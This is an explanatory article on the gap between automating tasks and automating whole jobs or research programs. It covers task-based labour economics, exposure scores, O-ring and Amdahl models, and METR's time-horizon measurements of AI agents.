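# Why automating tasks is not the same as automating jobs or research programs

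## What separates automating a task from automating a job or a research program?

Economists usually study automation by dividing jobs into tasks and asking which of them a machine can do. This method suits artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems tend to offer separate abilities, such as summarizing a contract or fixing a bug, and seldom replace a particular person outright. As of late 2026, they do many individual tasks as well as skilled workers, but few employers have handed over a whole job to them. This gap matters for predicting employment and how fast AI itself will improve.

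### The units of work

A task is a unit of work with its own input and output. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, uses the labor economist David Autor's definition in its review of automation forecasts, "a unit of work activity that produces output". For a software engineer, writing a test for a piece of code is a task. It takes the code as input and produces the test as output, and a colleague can judge the test without knowing about the engineer's other work.

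A job is a changing bundle of tasks held together by one person's responsibility for the result. O*NET OnLine, a US government site that describes occupations, lists 17 tasks for software developers. Some are what an outsider would expect, such as correcting errors in existing software, while others involve consulting customers, setting performance standards, supervising programmers and training users. An engineer who looks after a payment system does only some of these in a given week. When payments fail at night, that engineer has to fix the problem, whichever task went wrong.

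A research program is a sustained effort that chooses its own questions, runs studies, judges the results and changes direction. Suppose the same engineer joins a team that wants to train language models with less computing power. There are still tests to write, but nobody can give the team a complete task list at the start, because most of the tasks depend on results that don't exist yet. After a disappointing experiment, someone has to decide whether the idea was bad or the experiment was badly done.

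Full automation means that machines do the work to the required standard with no human contribution. If AI drafts the test and the engineer corrects it, the task is partially automated. If AI writes, runs and files the test without human review, the task is fully automated, but the job is still only partially automated. If the job were fully automated, the payment system would have no engineer. AI would find out what customers need, build it and deal with the failures at night. In the research program, AI might write and run every experiment that people choose, which is partial automation on a large scale. If the program were fully automated, AI would also choose the experiments and decide when to give up on an idea.

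Epoch AI points out that much of the research measuring automation blurs these distinctions, and the choice of unit can greatly change the estimate. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations machines could take over entirely, extrapolated to the rest, and estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk of automation. In 2016, researchers who analyzed tasks instead of whole occupations put the figure at 9% across the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

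### The task-based approach

The approach took its modern form in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, where Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) sought to explain why demand for educated workers had risen as computers spread. Their explanation distinguished routine tasks from nonroutine ones. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people don't understand their own procedure well enough to write the rules down. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a check.

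Their model fits on one line. Let R be the routine work that people do, N the nonroutine work, and C the computing equipment. Output is then

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Inside the bracket a computer is a perfect stand-in for a person, so firms replace R with C as computers get cheaper. Nonroutine work sits outside the bracket and multiplies it. With β at one half, a fourfold rise in R + C doubles output, and it also doubles what an extra hour of nonroutine work is worth. Economists call such inputs complements: each becomes more valuable when the other improves. Cheap computing can therefore strip a worker of some tasks and raise the demand for that worker's remaining ones.

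US data from 1960 to 1998 fit this account. Routine work declined from the 1970s while nonroutine cognitive work grew, fastest in the industries that computerized fastest. Autor and colleagues attributed almost half of the resulting shift in demand toward college graduates to changes in the work done within occupations that kept the same name. However, they also noted in a footnote that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work even though they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. A list of things a machine cannot do is therefore weak evidence that a job is safe.

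The border between routine and nonroutine tasks has since moved a long way. Machines now read handwriting and drive taxis through city traffic, because engineers learned to train software on examples where they could not write rules. But the 2003 model's structure still holds, in that the effect of automating one task depends on how that task combines with the others.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added the creation of new work to the analysis of automation. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans summarizes their 2019 framework as a contest between displacement, where machines take over tasks people used to do, and reinstatement, where innovation creates new tasks that people do better. Higher productivity may also increase demand for the product. A list of today's tasks can capture the displacement, but not the new tasks or the change in demand.

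More recent theory breaks tasks into smaller steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps, each of which a firm can give to a person, to a person with AI, or to AI alone within an unbroken chain of AI steps. Firms then bundle steps into tasks and tasks into jobs, weighing the gains from specialization against the costs of coordination. The best way to assign a step therefore depends partly on the steps next to it. If AI already does the steps on either side and each handover takes time, a firm may benefit from giving AI a step that a person does better.

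### How researchers compute an exposure score

To apply this to real occupations, researchers most often take lists of tasks from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Release 31.0 contains 18,838 task statements across 1,016 occupations, and each statement belongs to exactly one occupation. According to the database's *Task Statements* file, a task is "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and at least 3.0 on average importance. All others are "supplemental".

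An exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 went through the tasks with a rubric. In the paper's main measure, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Core tasks get twice the weight of supplemental ones, and the weights within an occupation add up to one. With weights w and task scores s, the occupation's exposure is

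A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here is the calculation for a cut-down software developer with five tasks. The ratings and the core and supplemental labels are invented.

| Task | Type | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct errors in existing software | Core | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Develop testing procedures | Core | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Consult customers about the design | Core | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
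| Prepare status reports | Supplemental | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Train users | Supplemental | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

The total is about 0.56. Across real occupations, the human raters' average was 0.30. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with more than half exposed.

The paper gives a task the top score if AI can at least halve the time it takes. An occupation that scored 1 on every task could therefore still need people for up to half of its present hours, so a score of 0.56 does not mean that AI can do 56% of the job.

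The weights are another weakness. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) use the same weighted sum in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, but derive the weights from how often workers report doing each task. They estimate that the top three tasks take up about 31% of the labor in an average occupation, though the median occupation has 19 tasks, so counting every task equally can mislead. But the surveys behind the database do not record how long a task takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi have to assume that all tasks in an occupation last equally long. This understates rare, lengthy work, so a two-day design review each month would count for less than a daily email.

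Better weights would still leave the addition itself. In a sum, raising one task's score from 0 to 1 adds that task's weight, whatever is happening to the others. If AI learned to consult customers, the developer in the table would go from 0.56 to 0.81, and the increase would be the same 0.25 whether this was the first task the developer handed over or the last. To an employer those are very different events, since only the last one removes the need for a developer. A task that limits the output of the whole, however well the other tasks go, is a bottleneck task, and a weighted average has no way to represent one. (Economists' "O-ring" models of production, in which one weak link can spoil the product, make the opposite assumption.)

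Adding up tasks to judge whether a job can be automated also works only if the list of tasks is complete and doesn't change. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if tasks are a poor description of how people actually do most work in an occupation. Gans argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) that firms change which tasks belong to a job in response to AI, sometimes without automating anything. A hospital whose AI reads the scans might combine consultation and oversight of the software in one job, or split them between two specialists.

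Even the task scores depend heavily on which model assigns them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer language models applied the 2023 rubric, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisory roles and about occupations that mix mental and physical work. Exposure scores remain a reasonable guide to where AI might be useful, but they are a poor estimate of how much of a job it could take over.

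### Three meanings of "the gap"

People who talk about a gap between automating tasks and automating jobs may mean any of three things, and they often cite evidence for one to support another.

AI may fail at a whole piece of work even when it succeeds at each part. For example, an AI agent might write sound functions, tests and documentation but still deliver a program that the client cannot use. To detect this, a tester has to assign the entire project, judge the product as a paying client would, and compare the result with the same system's scores on the components. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real remote-work projects, provides the whole-project results for this comparison. Lund and colleagues report that leading agents completed 2.5% of the sampled projects acceptably when the benchmark came out in 2025. Newer agents have since replaced those, but testing agents on whole projects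 is still the right design.

Another possibility, the remaining-work gap, is that the AI works and the employer uses it, but the tasks left over keep people employed. Radiologists interpret scans, but they also treat disease and sometimes perform minor procedures, according to *Radiologists*, a career page on the US government site My Next Move. If AI took over the routine sorting of images, Gans suggests, a radiologist could spend more time on diagnoses that combine several kinds of evidence. Records of workers' time, headcount and wages before and after adoption should show hours moving toward the remaining tasks while employment holds up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that when AI does 90% of a job, everyone moves to the other 10%. Gans replies that lawyers in that position might instead find there is less legal work and need fewer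 colleagues.

There is also an adoption gap, because organizations are slow to use what already works. The raters for *GPTs are GPTs* encountered this problem when they considered meetings and negotiations, where a language model could in theory help but several people would have to change their habits at once. IZA World of Labor's *How is new technology changing job design?* reports that past adoption was often slow and difficult, and that firms rearranged jobs around computers more in recessions than in good times.

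However, some firms that seem slow to adopt AI decline it because a person is cheaper. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) find in *Beyond Exposure* that exposure alone explains 14% of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, while an index that also includes workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI explains almost 60%. Comparing similar organizations with the same tools and similar costs can show whether the obstacle is organizational. It is if early adopters run the work with hardly any staff while the others carry on as before. If the early adopters keep their staff too, one of the other explanations is more likely.

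Employment figures alone cannot distinguish the three gaps, since a steady number of radiologists is compatible with all of them. Yet the gaps imply different forecasts. Better AI should narrow the whole-work gap, while the adoption gap can close with time even if AI stops improving. The remaining-work gap is hard to forecast because it can stay open through years of technical progress and then close quickly once AI can do the last few tasks.

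### Why forecasters care

Revenue from automation helps pay for AI development, so anyone projecting investment in AI has to estimate how much work it will take over. The difference between automating tasks and automating whole jobs matters even more for AI R&D, the research and engineering people do to improve AI systems. If AI could do all of this work, each improved system could carry out the next round of research, and the rounds might get shorter and shorter. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from speeding up research to far exceeding human ability.

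With partial automation, every round of research still needs people. Suppose a tenth of the work, measured by time, still needs a person and cannot overlap with the rest. Then research can go at most ten times as fast as before, even if AI does the other nine tenths instantly. Ten years of progress in one year would still be extraordinary. The gain from the final step to full automation therefore depends on how small the human share has become by then, and on whether something else, such as the computing power available for experiments, already limits the pace.

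Forecasting surveys do not always distinguish automating tasks from automating a research program. Epoch AI describes a 2022 survey of 738 machine-learning researchers that asked when AI would be technically able to do all the tasks of an AI researcher. A respondent could give the year when AI can do each task separately, which might come well before any AI system can run a research program from start to finish.

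## Why can a job survive when most of its tasks are automated?

Suppose a building surveyor spends ten hours on each report about a house, one hour on each of ten tasks. Nine are desk tasks, such as checking planning records and pricing repairs, and the tenth is walking through the house. If AI did the nine desk tasks instantly, for free, and as well as the surveyor, there would still be a job for a surveyor, because nobody can send out a report until someone has seen the house. It is less obvious how many surveyors would have that job or what it would pay.

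### How much faster the work can go

Suppose a share f of the working time goes to tasks that AI speeds up by a factor s. Work that used to take one hour then takes (1−f) hours for the untouched part plus f/s hours for the rest, so the overall speedup is

1 / ((1−f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. For the surveyor, f is 0.9 and s is infinite, so the overall speedup is 1/0.1, or 10, and a report takes one hour instead of ten. The limit is the same for research that leaves a tenth of the work to people.

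If AI only doubles the speed of the nine desk tasks, which is enough for the top mark in the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, the surveyor works about 1.8 times as fast. If it makes those tasks ten times as fast, the total speedup is 5.3, and even infinitely fast desk work would not quite double the surveyor's output again. Once the desk work is nearly instant, halving the time for the house visit increases output more than any further progress on the other nine tasks.

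To get from output to employment, we need to know how many more reports people would buy. Suppose that the surveyor's time is the only cost, that hourly pay stays the same and that competition makes firms pass on the whole saving. The price of a report then falls to a tenth. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly sales respond to price. If it is constant, sales grow by a factor of 10^ε. Each report needs a tenth of the labor, so employment changes by a factor of

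10^ε / 10 = 10^(ε−1)

| Price elasticity | Reports sold, compared with before | Surveyors employed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% |
| 1 | 10 times | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 316% |

Reading "90% of tasks automated" as "90% fewer jobs" assumes the top row, where customers buy no more at a tenth of the price. House surveys are probably near that row, since few people would move house because surveys got cheap. Custom software might be closer to the bottom. The elasticity can also fall as prices fall, because customers eventually have all they want. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas names this elasticity as one of two things that decide how workers fare, along with the number of tasks in the job. The job survives in every row, but in the 0.5 row about two thirds of the people who held it have to find other work.

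### When one bad task spoils the product

So far AI has done the desk work exactly as well as the surveyor. If it does the work better or worse, that can change the value of the surveyor's own part. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In O-ring production the qualities of the tasks multiply:

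Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q can stand for the probability that a task is done correctly. If all ten tasks have a q of 0.95, output is about 0.60. If AI does nine of them at 0.8, output falls to 0.13 even when the tenth is perfect, although the average quality is still 0.82. A surveying firm would have good reason to turn down that AI even if it were free.

Because the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, improving the house visit also adds more to output when the other tasks are done well. Raising its quality from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.013 when the other nine tasks are at 0.8, and 0.1 when they are perfect. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, David Autor used the O-ring model to explain why automation can raise the value of the steps left to people.

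Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to one worker's day. In the Amdahl calculation, the surveyor used the spare hours to visit more houses. In their model the spare hours go into doing the remaining tasks better. Imas sets out the steps. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by a productivity number a. With the time spread evenly, each task gets h/n hours and output is (ah/n)ⁿ. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ. If it does this for k tasks, the worker divides the same h hours among the n−k tasks that remain, and output becomes

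θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k)

If a machine takes over one of ten tasks, the worker has 11% more time for each of the other nine. Because output is the product of how well each task is done, these nine gains together multiply it by 2.6. Output therefore rises as long as the machine does its task at least 39% as well as the worker did.

The same formula shows why automation can come in lumps. Suppose each machine does its task 70% as well as the worker originally did, and costs as much to rent as the whole job used to produce. For a job with ten tasks, the formula gives these results:

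| Tasks automated | Output | Machine rent | Left after rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 3 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 5.15 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5.38 | 5 | 0.38 |

Automating one or two tasks loses money, but automating three together is profitable because each machine raises the return on the others. With machines 68% as good as the worker, the firm would have automated nothing, so a slight improvement takes it from no machines to three. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer and colleagues also find that adoption happens in jumps, though in their model the jumps come from the order of the steps.

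The last column also shows how labor income can rise. With three machines, 16% more is left to pay the worker, who now does seven tasks instead of ten. If employers compete for workers, some of that increase should go to wages.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add tasks up, will overstate displacement when tasks are complements. But this depends on demand. In the table, a worker with three machines produces about four times as much as before. If better work counts the same as more work, and customers want only twice as much of it, employers need about half as many workers, which is a bigger loss than the 30% of tasks the machines took over. Goldfarb accepts this condition in Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, a podcast interview, where he says that if a firm's workers produce more, someone has to want the extra output.

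The large gains also come from assuming that quality rises in proportion to time, without limit. A surveyor who spends ten hours in a house instead of one will find more faults, but probably not ten times as many. Seth Benzell, one of the podcast's hosts, made a similar point to Goldfarb, doubting that doctors relieved of diagnosis could use the spare hours to improve their bedside manner, since some people are simply bad at it. Goldfarb replied that doctors would still spend more time with patients, but conceded that today's doctors might then be the wrong people for the job.

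There is some evidence that automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) describes US mills that wove coarse cotton in the 19th century. As machines took over more of the weaving, weavers still had to replace empty bobbins and mend broken threads, often with the loom stopped, so their speed and care determined how much cloth they produced. New weavers took about a year to reach full speed, and by then they produced four times as much per hour as when they started. Weavers' real pay rose substantially over the century.

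The same paper includes a modern test using online job advertisements. After firms sharply increased their hiring of software developers, a sign that they were building their own systems, they asked for more skills in other jobs too and offered most groups of workers higher pay. This supports the prediction about pay, but advertisements show whom firms want to hire and are weak evidence of how many people they keep employing. Bessen and colleagues also found signs that the software displaced workers in manual jobs.

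### From complements to substitutes

Multiplying qualities is a strong assumption, and adding them up is equally strong in the other direction. Economists cover the range between with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

Y = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Each x is the amount of effective work put into a task, and the weights w add up to one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is near 0, the tasks are needed in fixed proportions and the scarcest one limits output. When σ = 1, the formula becomes a weighted product, like the 2003 model of routine and nonroutine work. When σ is infinite, it becomes a plain sum, which is how exposure scores combine tasks.

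*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses this function for a worker with two tasks, who hands a task to a machine only if the machine is better at it. In that model, the time the worker spends on each task is fixed. Whether the worker can shift time between tasks matters a great deal. Suppose AI supplies a hundred times as much desk work as before, and the surveyor either keeps spending one hour in ten on house visits or spends all ten hours on them. Output before AI is 1.

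| σ | Output if time stays put | Output if all time moves to visits | Visits' share of the value after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 53 | 53% |
| 1 | 63 | 79 | 10% |
| 2 | 83 | 87 | 3% |
| Infinite | 90 | 91 | 1% |

(The last column is the share that would go to the surveyor if each input earned what an extra unit of it adds to output.)

In the top row, a hundredfold increase in desk work does not raise output until the surveyor shifts time away from desk work. Output then rises tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. Further down the table, this shift hardly matters because output rises sharply with or without it, and almost all of the output's value comes from the machines. The same effect appears across a whole economy in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth. The faster workers move to the tasks that AI cannot do, the less those tasks hold back output.

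We can't yet say which row a real job, such as surveying or software engineering, belongs in. When Benzell asked whether tasks within a job are more complementary than σ = 1, Goldfarb said that this probably varies a lot between jobs and that there is no good data yet, partly because economists had been working with models of substitution and had not looked. He added that the standard models had always allowed for complements. There is good reason to expect complements within a job, since employers would have less reason to combine tasks that had little to do with each other.

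### Which tasks the machine takes

Pay also depends on how many other people could do the work that is left. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both spent much of their time on routine tasks that software took over. For accounting clerks, software took over mostly the easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left problem-solving that took training. For inventory clerks, it took over the harder tasks, such as computing prices, and left the counting and stocking.

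In Autor and Thompson's model, everyone in an occupation has to be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. If machines take the easy tasks, the average difficulty of the work rises, fewer people qualify for it, and wages go up while employment falls. If machines take the hard tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and wages fall. Both predictions are relative to the rest of the economy, and the figures for the two kinds of clerk match them:

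| | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

(Pay is adjusted for inflation.)

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had gone and which were new. They judged how expert a task was by the words in its description, on the theory that specialized work needs field-specific words that are rare in everyday English. When occupations lost their less expert tasks, wages tended to rise and employment to fall. The opposite tended to happen when they lost their expert tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment tending to fall in occupations that lost tasks overall.

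The number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because software made them so productive that fewer clerks could do all the bookkeeping businesses wanted, as in the upper rows of the demand table. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is a plausible alternative. Similarly, the spread of large warehouses may explain some of the growth in the number of inventory clerks.

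Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI's effect on jobs depends on which tasks it automates as well as how many. This matters because AI, unlike earlier software, can often do the expert part of a job. Goldfarb suggests that if AI gets good enough at diagnosis, a new kind of medical professional could emerge, with much less schooling than a doctor and trained mainly to deal with patients. These professionals might outnumber today's doctors and earn less than they do.

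People in the same occupation can also fare very differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) estimates workers' skills at different tasks from their wages and job changes, then projects what happens when language models automate information processing. In the projection, office workers who were especially good at processing information lose their advantage, leave and take large pay cuts. Their colleagues who are better with customers stay and earn more. The biggest gains go to outsiders who had avoided office work because they were bad at the part that AI now does. Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so the projection includes only the effects of the changed mix of tasks, not any fall in demand for workers.

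### Where the argument weakens

In all these models the remaining tasks stay with the same kind of worker. An employer might instead redesign the job around the bottleneck. The surveying firm could dismiss its surveyors and pay someone less qualified to walk through houses with a camera. Economist Luis Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The task is not the job* calls a job a weak bundle if the firm can separate a task from the rest cheaply, and a strong bundle if it can't. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and US employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who remain plan complicated trips, and their average weekly earnings have risen from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average.

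According to Garicano, a job's bundle of tasks is harder to split up if the employer can't predict which tasks a customer will need, if doing one task makes a person better at another, or if someone has to answer for the result, as an accountant does when signing an audit. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, develops a formal model in which AI's effect on an occupation depends on how much splitting up the bundle costs.

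Gans responds to the redesign problem with a model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*. In the model, splitting a job creates extra work, because whoever takes over the next task has to reconstruct what happened before. Automation tends to split a job if the machine has standard interfaces that anyone can use, and to widen it if running the machine takes knowledge that the jobholder already has. Gans also finds that keeping a senior job intact can eliminate the junior role that used to do the automated task, so even a strong bundle may protect only some of the people involved. Goldfarb expects jobs to stay roughly as they are in the short run and the whole system of professions to change in the long run, so the case for survival is stronger over a few years than over a few decades.

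One person may also be able to do the bottleneck task for many machines. If a surveyor could inspect ten houses at once over video, the tenth task would need only a tenth of the labor per report, and Amdahl's limit would rise from 10 to 100. This is roughly what happened to weavers, who tended more and more looms. Bessen and colleagues report that the labor needed for a yard of cloth fell by 98% over the 19th century, and that about a quarter of the drop came from better work by the weavers. Mills then had to sell fifty times as much cloth to provide the same hours of work. Freund and Mann note that large numbers of weavers remained in work after the power loom arrived, but with the same fall in labor per unit, an occupation whose customers wanted only five times as much would shrink by 90%.

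The protection disappears if AI can do the last task, and Imas argues that firms will try hardest to automate that one. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm saves only part of a worker's time when 19 other tasks still need a person, but it saves the whole wage bill when none do. Jobs with few tasks are therefore in more danger than their exposure scores suggest. Imas's example is long-haul trucking, where driving is most of the work. Few jobs are this narrow. Freund and Mann sorted work into 38 broad kinds of task and estimated that workers spend more than half their time on one kind in only 2% of occupations.

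A reader of Imas's essay pointed out that workers in O-ring jobs could become more and more valuable until AI can do nearly everything, and then suddenly lose their jobs, so rising wages would not be evidence that a job is safe. In other jobs, the losses would be steady and foreseeable.

Goldfarb's account of the focus effect is a partial reply. As machines take over other tasks, people have more time for the remaining ones and do them better, so a machine has to beat someone who does little else. In the ten-task example, a worker with one task left spends ten times as long on it as before, and a machine that only matched the worker's old standard would make the product far worse. But this protects the job only if, again, quality can keep improving. If the last task is one that people get either right or wrong, such as confirming a customer's identity, extra attention soon stops helping,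 and the machine only has to get it right as often as the worker does.

Gans acknowledges that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat. The worker's contribution may be worth more than ever, but the firm can fall back on full automation if they can't agree on pay. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which models the whole economy, total wages rise during the early stages of automation, then peak and fall as the last tasks are automated, while output keeps growing. Average pay may give little warning of this fall. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that total labor income can collapse close to full automation even if pay in each remaining job holds up, because so few jobs are left.

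## Do small errors add up over long pieces of work?

A surveyor whose AI does nine tasks out of ten keeps a job because of the tenth. People may also have to stay involved when AI can do every task, if the work is long enough to give it many chances to go wrong. Suppose a project has n steps, the AI gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance that the whole project succeeds is

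p^n

This is Kremer's O-ring product with the same quality for every task. If p is 0.99 and there are 100 steps, the project succeeds about 37% of the time. If p is 0.999, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Someone who checked a few dozen steps could easily miss the difference between those two systems. If real work is like this, a small improvement in reliability at each step could close a wide gap between doing the steps and doing the whole project.

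### The half-life model

Steps are hard to count, since writing a function could be one step or forty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time a person would need instead. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

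S(t) = (1/2)^(t/H)

where H is the agent's half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Solving for t gives the longest task that the agent can do at a required success rate p:

t = H × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

If H is 16 hours, or two working days, the agent can do tasks of about 5 hours at 80% reliability (0.322 × 16 hours), about 14 minutes at 99% (0.0145 × 16 hours), and less than a minute and a half at 99.9%. The two-day figure is therefore of very little use to an employer who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred.

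### How METR measures time horizons

The data behind Ord's model came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

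According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

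P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In early 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new set, the 50% horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. Forecasters often extend this trend into the future.

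The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. METR's own figures are lower:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by half-life | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 3.9 hours | Just over 1 hour |

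(The first two rows use the older tasks. METR's 80% figure for GPT-5 is as quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong.)

These agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate allows. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a curve that is equivalent to

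S(t) = (1/2)^((t/H)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If k is 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours and a 99% horizon of 50 seconds. But it does better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than 16 hours.

However, some of the shortfall in the table comes from the logistic curve METR fits to the results. The curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few unexpected ones flatten it, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. For a 50% horizon of 9 hours,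 the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so most of the discrepancy disappears.

Nobody has a good measurement of the 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and that we can't tell from the data which is right. The 14 minutes above comes from one simple model, and the true figure could be much shorter.

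### Why the newest models are hard to measure

Even the 50% horizon has become very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. She explains that the model nearly saturated the tasks, and it's hard to estimate where an agent starts to fail from a test with few failures. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had no task longer than 30 hours, so a handful of tasks can change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

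The growth trend is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis treating the human completion times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. When the human times were all off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

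In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added much longer tasks, with estimated human completion times, and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

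Longer coding tests are not much help for work like this. There is no automatic check for whether an evaluation is useful, so an expert has to read each one. If none of the designs was useful, the models probably lacked some ability that the task needed from the start, rather than making small errors that added up.

### Why longer work may be only slightly harder

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a large study from MIT, found a much weaker relation between task length and success. The researchers wrote 12,078 specific examples of 6,648 tasks from the O*NET database, had 41 language models respond to them, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with relevant work experience. A response counted as a success if the rater thought a manager could use it without edits. Across all models, 60% of responses passed, and the success rate fell by only about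 6.6 percentage points when a task took people ten times longer.

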